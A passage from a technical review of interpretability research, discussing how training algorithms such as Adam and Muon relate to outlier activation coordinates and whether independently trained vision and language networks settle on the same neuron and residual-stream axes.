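Park and colleagues then trained the full version on one trillion tokens, and outliers never developed. The model used an ordinary softmax, and many of its heads still attended heavily to the first tokens. In the Adam-trained model, such heads gave most other tokens very negative scores, with large values in a few query and key coordinates. In the Muon-trained model, the scores were more balanced, and the query and key values were spread over many coordinates. Attending to the first token therefore doesn't require outliers, even if an ordinary softmax encouraged them in Kaul and colleagues' experiments.

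Other results fit less well. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six training algorithms in models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They divided the largest absolute coordinate of each activation vector by its median absolute coordinate. Muon had the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo, which also passes Singh's test, had the highest. Higher learning rates increased the ratio for every algorithm.

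The architecture may account for some of this, because it used RMSNorm, which normally has a separate gain for each coordinate. Vlassis and colleagues also measured the ratio near the output, where He and colleagues rarely saw the most extreme outliers. But neither point explains why Shampoo did worse than Adam. A rotation-equivariant optimizer doesn't favor particular axes, but outliers can still be large if another part of the network favors them.

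The choice of algorithm may also matter less late in training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) trained models to imitate other models (distillation), using either Adam or Muon. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one other. If a model already has outliers, there is no particular reason to expect an algorithm that treats all directions alike to remove them.

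Training can also penalise outliers directly. *TWEO* adds a loss term that reduces the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20 without changing the architecture, and reports performance comparable to standard training. Extreme values evidently aren't necessary for good performance, whatever causes them.

### Why a few large coordinates?

Adam's dependence on the axes doesn't by itself explain why it produces a few huge coordinates. On the first step it moves every weight by about the same amount, which would seem to spread changes evenly. A complete explanation has to cover both why activations grow large along some direction and why that direction then lines up with a coordinate axis.

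He and colleagues derived an equation that separates these two effects. Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

n²d × kurtosis + (sum of squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX) = (sum of squared entries of XXᵀ),

where the kurtosis is their version. The right side contains only dot products between tokens, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change it. It is large when many tokens have similar activation vectors. The left side splits this total between outliers and correlations among different coordinates.

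For example, suppose every token has the activation vector (2, 0, 0, 0). The kurtosis is 4, the off-diagonal entries are zero, and the total is n² × 4 × 4 = 16n². If every token instead has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), the kurtosis is 1, but the twelve off-diagonal entries contribute 12n², so the total is again 16n². In both cases all tokens point in the same direction, but that direction lies along a coordinate axis only in the first case.

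In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, the layer with the most extreme outliers was also the one where tokens' activation vectors were most similar, with average similarity peaking above 0.8. Normalisation without gains does not depend on the choice of basis, but it may still contribute to outliers by affecting how large the tokens' component along their shared direction becomes. The training algorithm affects whether that direction lines up with a coordinate.

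*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) applies the same idea to SOAP. It argues that Adam concentrates the total in the kurtosis term, while SOAP can move some of it into correlations between coordinates. It also proves that the main second-order contribution to kurtosis growth is no larger under SOAP than under algorithms that scale each coordinate separately. The proof leaves out smaller terms and compares growth rates, so it doesn't predict which coordinates will become outliers or how large they will get.

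Kaul and colleagues noticed that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models were those acting on the outlier coordinates. Adam could produce such weights by amplifying small but consistent gradients. If a weight's gradient is always 0.001, the ratio m/√v in Adam's update stays near 1, and the weight moves by about the full learning rate at every step. If the gradient instead alternates between 1 and −1, it averages to nearly zero and the weight hardly moves. A coordinate whose weights receive small but consistent gradients could therefore keep growing. None of the experiments above isolates this possible mechanism, and it doesn't explain why the outliers shrink so much when layers use different bases.

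### Do the results carry over to large models?

Experiments that change how a model trains have tested ε in models of up to 7 billion parameters and Muon, in a different model, on up to one trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter runs used only 6 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a model of that size usually receives. *QuaRot* removes outliers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model by rotating it after training. With 4-bit numbers throughout, perplexity rises by at most 0.47. This confirms that a large model's outputs don't depend on having outlier coordinates, but it doesn't show that Adam created them.

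Kurtosis is also hard to compare across models of different sizes. Kaul and colleagues point out that if one coordinate dominates a vector, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. In their standard GPT-2 models, kurtosis rose from 141.5 at 130 million parameters to 351.9 at 1.4 billion, and some of that increase may come from the wider residual stream.

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that most leading open mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, now train their weight matrices with Muon. But DeepSeek-V4, for example, still uses AdamW, a common variant of Adam, for its embeddings, output matrix and normalisation gains. Park and colleagues' model with Muon, Adam-trained embeddings and ordinary normalisation gains had an excess kurtosis of 1,575, so DeepSeek-V4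 may also have outlier coordinates.

DeepSeek-V4's developers linked sudden jumps in its training loss to outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, but large values don't have to be concentrated in a few coordinates. In Hernanz's small models, the inputs to the first mixture-of-experts layer had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 when trained with Muon and 0.07 with AdamW, so Muon can strengthen a direction that all tokens share. Comparing the kurtosis before and after a random rotation would show whether such a direction lies along a few coordinates or is spread over many.

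## Do independently trained networks settle on the same axes?

Even if training makes some axes special in one network, it might make different axes special in another that starts from different random weights. To find out, we can run both networks on the same inputs and check whether single units in one respond like single units in the other. If the axes are arbitrary, a unit should match the other network's units no better than it matches random mixtures of them. This test needs no human labels, unlike the tests that score units against labelled concepts, so it also works for units whose role nobody can describe.

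An axis can recur across networks without being interpretable, and vice versa. Every network might develop a unit that responds to both academic citations and Korean text, which would be hard to interpret. Or one network might have an interpretable unit for plurals that doesn't recur in another network, which spreads plurals over many units.

### Why common similarity measures miss the axes

Suppose we record two networks' activations in tables X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. A popular way to compare them is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear version, we compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. If we rotate the first network's activations by Q, its table becomes

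(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

so the score can't change. Orthogonal Procrustes is blind to rotation for a different reason. It searches for the orthogonal matrix Q that makes ‖XQ − Y‖ as small as possible, and if we rotate X beforehand, the search finds a different Q and the same minimum.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey dozens of such measures and list the transformations each one is invariant to. They argue that a measure should be invariant to exactly the transformations we regard as unimportant. CKA is invariant to rotation, so it is a reasonable choice for testing whether two residual streams hold the same information, since the architecture allows us to rotate the stream. To test whether axes recur, we need a measure that is invariant to reordering the units but not to arbitrary rotations.

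| Measure | Transformations it ignores | Can it detect recurring axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis | all invertible, plus shifts | no |
| CKA | orthogonal, plus overall scaling and shifts | no |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | orthogonal | no |
| Soft matching distance | permutations, plus overall scaling and shifts | yes |
| Average correlation between matched units | permutations with positive scaling, plus shifts | yes |

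### Matching units one by one

The simplest suitable measure pairs each unit in one network with a different unit in the other so that the average correlation across pairs is as high as possible. Standard algorithms find the best pairing efficiently, without trying every possible one, which would take far too long.

This measure changes when units are rotated but not when they are reordered, as our layer with one plural unit and one French unit shows. We use four sentences, one for each combination of English or French and singular or plural. If a second network has the same two units in the opposite order, the best pairing has an average correlation of 1. If its units are instead at 45 degrees to the first network's, each mixed unit has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with the plural unit and with the French unit, and the best pairing averages 0.71. CKA is 1 in both cases.

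One-to-one pairing requires networks of equal width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends it to unequal widths by letting a unit match several units partially. For networks with N and M units, each match gets a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to 1/N for each unit in the first network and 1/M for each unit in the second. The soft matching score is the highest weighted sum of correlations that these constraints allow.

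Matching every unit to its best partner, with no other constraint, can give two unrelated networks perfect scores with a third. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, with nothing in common, and network Z contains copies of all six. Every unit in X and Y then has a perfect partner in Z, so both networks score 1 with Z, although they score 0 with each other. Under soft matching, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but only 1/6 can be assigned to its copy in Z. The rest must go to unrelated units, so X's score with Z is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5.

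### Vision networks match better than chance, but not closely

Khosla and Williams compared image classifiers that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training photographs. They gradually rotated one network's activations, as Bau and colleagues had done when counting concept detectors, and recomputed the soft matching score at each step. The score fell as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers and in all three kinds of comparison. So the native axes of these networks agree more than we would expect by chance.

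Independently trained networks don't settle on closely matching axes. Brown and colleagues measured the correlation between two networks' neurons after reordering them to match as well as possible. The correlation stayed far below 1 and hardly changed when they made a ResNet-20 up to 32 times wider.

A successful merge of two wide networks is weak evidence that their neurons match. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's and then averaging the two sets of weights often produces a network that works well, and this is commonly taken as evidence that the neurons correspond. But Brown and colleagues found that merging gets easier with width even without reordering. Averaging a trained network with a random one also does less damage in wider networks. Wide networks evidently tolerate noise better, so they may merge well even if their neurons don't match.

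Brown and colleagues found that two untrained networks usually had better-matched neurons than two trained ones. An untrained wide layer contains many random filters drawn from the same distribution, so most filters have a similar one in the other network. This finding seems to contradict the soft matching results, but the two comparisons have different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, while Khosla and Williams compared native axes with rotated ones. Training can make two networks less alike overall and still leave their native axes better aligned than rotated ones.

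The poor match is consistent with the earlier finding that later layers can't recover from a random rotation just before a nonlinearity, since many different bases may work well even if a randomly chosen one almost never does.

Godfrey and colleagues used accuracy to test how closely the axes of two networks match. They joined the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another with a "stitching" layer, and trained only that layer. The original accuracy was about 91%. When the stitching layer could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy dropped by less than ten percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. When it could apply any linear map and shift, accuracy hardly dropped.

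The flexible stitch works better, which confirms that the networks aren't just reordered copies of each other. But reordering and rescaling did better than low-rank linear maps, even though those maps have more parameters, so matching single channels captures part of the real correspondence between the networks. As a control, we could rotate one network's channels at random and then stitch the networks by reordering and rescaling. A much larger loss would show that the original stitch's success depends on the native axes.

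Brown and colleagues found that neurons in the later layers of two networks match much better when the networks share their early layers. They copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. The match improved in both a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Some of the disagreement between networks therefore seems to come from arbitrary differences between their early layers, which carry over into later layers.

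### Twelve language models

Researchers usually regard the coordinates of a language model's residual stream as arbitrary, and few had tested whether the same axes recur across models. In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues reported such a test on 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Pythia and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

They recorded the residual stream after each block and averaged it over the tokens of each sentence. For every unit of a target, such as another model, they used one set of sentences to find the single coordinate that correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They then measured the correlations of the same pairs on new sentences. This looser rule lets several units share a coordinate, which gives a wider model an advantage. But rotating a model doesn't change its width, so the rule doesn't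 favour native axes over rotated ones.

Using 627 sentences, de Varda and colleagues first compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a difference of 0.021 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The native axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs, and the correlation declined as the axes were rotated further. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

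Most of the match between single coordinates therefore remains after rotation. The networks represent the sentences in similar ways, so even random directions in one network correlate somewhat with coordinates in another. The native axes add a small amount to the match, and this amount is consistent across architectures.

A few very large coordinates could produce such a difference on their own. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, a random rotation spreads it over every new axis, so the new axes all respond alike. They would then match most targets worse than the original axes do, even if no other original axis recurred across networks. De Varda and colleagues left out each sentence's first token and any final punctuation because the huge activations on these tokens had inflated their results. They also scaled every coordinate to the same variance, which removes the problem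 if done before rotating.

### Brain scans and linguistic features

The second target was the human brain. The researchers used brain scans of people reading the same sentences and matched each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, in the regions that process language. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models showed a drop in both. Correlations this low are unsurprising, since a voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.1 on average. But when de Varda and colleagues stopped counting negative correlations as matches, the unrotated axes' advantage in the second experiment became marginal, which they trace to the late layers of the largest GPT-2.

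The third set of targets tests whether the axes are interpretable, whereas matches with other models or with voxels test whether the axes recur. This set included judgements of whether an invented word has the right ending, 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, and category statements such as "caterpillars, and other insects" as opposed to "gems". It also included people's ratings of words on six sensory scales, such as how strongly one can see or hear the thing a word names, and on three emotional scales.

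| Target | Advantage of native over rotated axes | Models with an advantage | Correlation after the best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column gives the optimal score, which is the score for the best rotation found by gradient descent. It was higher than the native score for every model and every target. Except in the brain data, the gap between the optimal and native scores was much larger than the gap between the native and random scores. With all the voxels in the language regions, the random, native and optimal scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other, so the native axes covered about a third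 of the distance from random to optimal.

de Varda and colleagues describe the axes as "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available. For the linguistic features, we shouldn't read too much into the height of the optimum. One rotation served all the tasks almost as well as separate rotations did, which might suggest that each model has a hidden set of natural axes. But the tasks involve only 23 quantities, and the models have at least 768 coordinates. If each quantity has its own direction and these directions are roughly perpendicular, a rotation can turn one axis towards each of them. The high scores show that the directions exist, but they leave hundreds of other axes undetermined.

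### Sparser readouts, and an effect that grows with training

de Varda and colleagues next trained ridge probes to predict the linguistic features and measured the kurtosis of the probe weights. In every model it was higher in the native basis than after random rotations, so fewer coordinates carried most of the weight. They suggest that sparse readouts could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test this. The probes are also the researchers' own, so the result doesn't show that the model's later layers read only a few coordinates.

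To see when the preference arises, they compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points during training. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the two in each pair differed only in their random seed, which also sets the order of the training data. Before training, native axes scored higher than rotated ones by an average of 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the end, the average advantage was 0.014, and much of the increase came after the first 60 billion tokens. Most of the preference must therefore come from training rather than from the architecture alone.

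At every size except the smallest, the match between single coordinates peaked early in training, then fell and only partly recovered. Meanwhile, the native axes' advantage over rotated axes kept growing. The same distinction reconciles the vision results, because two networks' units can become less similar overall while the advantage of their native axes over rotated ones grows.

### Are two transformers' bases randomly rotated?

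*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. McCann compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random starts. For each pair, he used orthogonal Procrustes to find the matrix R that best maps one model's residual-stream activations onto the other's, then tested whether R resembles a random rotation.

One of his tests measures the distance between R and the identity matrix I. For an orthogonal matrix in d dimensions,

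‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. The average across pairs and layers was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R were also distributed as expected for random rotations.

These two tests can't determine whether axes recur, because a permutation of the coordinates could pass the first and almost pass the second, even though it perfectly matches every axis in one model with an axis in the other. A permutation that moves every coordinate has a trace of exactly zero and a distance from I of exactly 32. If it moves them all in a single cycle, its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle, much like those of a random rotation.

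The distance from R to the nearest permutation is more informative. McCann reports 29.6, and a pure reordering would give 0, so these models are clearly not reordered copies of each other. By the same formula, 29.6 means that the axes have an average weight of about 0.14 on their assigned partners. Choosing partners with large weights can explain most or all of that. Even in a random 512 × 512 rotation, where typical entries are about 0.04, the largest in each row averages about 0.13, or 0.14 if we ignore signs.

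This test could still miss a weak preference. Suppose each axis had one true partner, with a weight of about 0.1, among 511 random weights. The partner would account for only 1% of the axis's squared length and often wouldn't be the largest weight in its row, so the distance to the nearest permutation would hardly change. De Varda and colleagues can detect effects this small because they compare the native axes directly with rotated ones and average over hundreds of coordinates. Their training experiment included Pythia models of the same size as McCann's, and the native axes had an advantage of about 0.009 or more at every size by the end of training. The two studies are compatible if the relation between two models' bases is random except for a small part.

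R may look more random than the true relation between the networks. Directions along which the activations barely vary have little influence on the Procrustes fit, so noise may determine how R maps them.

McCann also applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one model to the activations of another. At every site from the third block onwards, the SAE reconstructed the activations worse than predicting their average would. When McCann first rotated the activations by R, the SAE recovered 85–99% of their variance. This is strong practical evidence that a rotation captures most of the relation between the models. It doesn't capture all of it, because even after the rotation, the same latent's activations in two models had an average correlation of only 0.25–0.44.

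Another of his results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When he trained a separate SAE on each model, the dictionary directions in the middle layers matched directions in the other model's dictionary with an average cosine of 0.91–0.93, with no rotation applied. But a random R should turn each feature almost perpendicular to its original direction. The best match among 4,096 random directions would then typically have a cosine of about 0.16. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random weights and kept much of them, which would explain the close matches. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders also kept many of the directions they started with.

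Within a single training run, the axes are much more stable. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia run, the distance from R to I in one layer was 16.8, so each coordinate kept an average weight of about 0.72 on itself. This result, like those from the frozen blocks in the vision experiments, suggests that a shared history fixes much of the basis. A finding about a numbered coordinate may therefore hold across checkpoints of one run even though it wouldn't hold in a second run.

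### How hard tasks could force neurons to agree

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, August 2026) offers a mathematical reason for neurons to recur across networks. It distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a shift turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which each neuron in one network is a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other. Its first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment.

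The argument relies on the bends that ReLU creates. Let z₁ and z₂ be the inputs to two ReLU neurons in network A, and suppose a value in the next layer is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). This function is made of flat pieces that meet at bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. If network B's neurons were at 45 degrees to A's, its bends would lie along z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂ instead. A linear map of the next layer's values cannot move a bend. So if a linear map relates the two networks both before the ReLU and in the next layer, their bends must coincide, and B's neurons must be rescaled copies of A's.

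The theorem is closely related to the earlier result that ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling, but it compares two networks that may have different weights throughout, rather than rewritings of one network.

A neuron's bend matters only if the neuron's input is positive for some data and negative for other data, and the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of such neurons with which any network of the given design can solve it. They prove that in a layer with d neurons, at least m/d of the axes match. For example, if m is at least 400 in a layer of 512 neurons, at least 78% of the axes must match.

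A second theorem could explain why two networks would be weakly aligned. If their outputs agree up to a linear map and a shift, and neither network has redundant neurons, then their neurons also match in each earlier layer, going back one layer at a time. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". The theorem holds for all weights except a set with zero volume.

The theorems explain why coordinate-wise nonlinearities and demanding tasks should favour recurring axes, but they don't predict how closely real networks will match. Real networks are only approximately aligned, and the versions of the theorems for that case contain constants that nobody has calculated. We also don't know how close trained networks come to having no redundant neurons, or whether training tends towards the exceptional weights. The poor match that Brown and colleagues found in very wide networks fits the theory if most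 of the extra neurons are unnecessary, because widening a layer then raises d without raising m. But the poor match also means that the guarantee may be weak for the networks people use.

### Why the theory doesn't cover the residual stream

In a transformer, the argument applies to the neurons inside the MLP blocks but not to the coordinates of the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on those coordinates one at a time, so there are no bends to fix their directions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that two transformers' residual streams should agree up to a linear map and a shift, with no preference for the native axes. They argue that an earlier study found no recurring axes in vision transformers because it looked in the residual stream.

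De Varda and colleagues found the preference in the residual stream too, so it needs another explanation. They suggest the Adam optimizer, which earlier experiments linked to extreme residual-stream coordinates. They also suggest that the tuning of single neurons could carry over to the stream. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons will respond much as they do, so if those neurons recur in another model, the coordinate may too. Nobody has tested whether the coordinates that match best are the ones that receive most of their input from a few neurons.

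Comparisons between vision and language may also depend on where in the network the axes are measured. A 2026 study by Meenakshi Khosla and others applied the same gradual rotations to vision and hearing networks and to the sensory areas of the brain. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes in that study came much closer to the optimum than those of language models do, and suggest that language may require the same units to serve many purposes at once. But convolutional vision networks usually apply a nonlinearity to each channel, whereas the language results come from a part of the network that has none. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to language until someone runs the same test on MLP neurons in language models.
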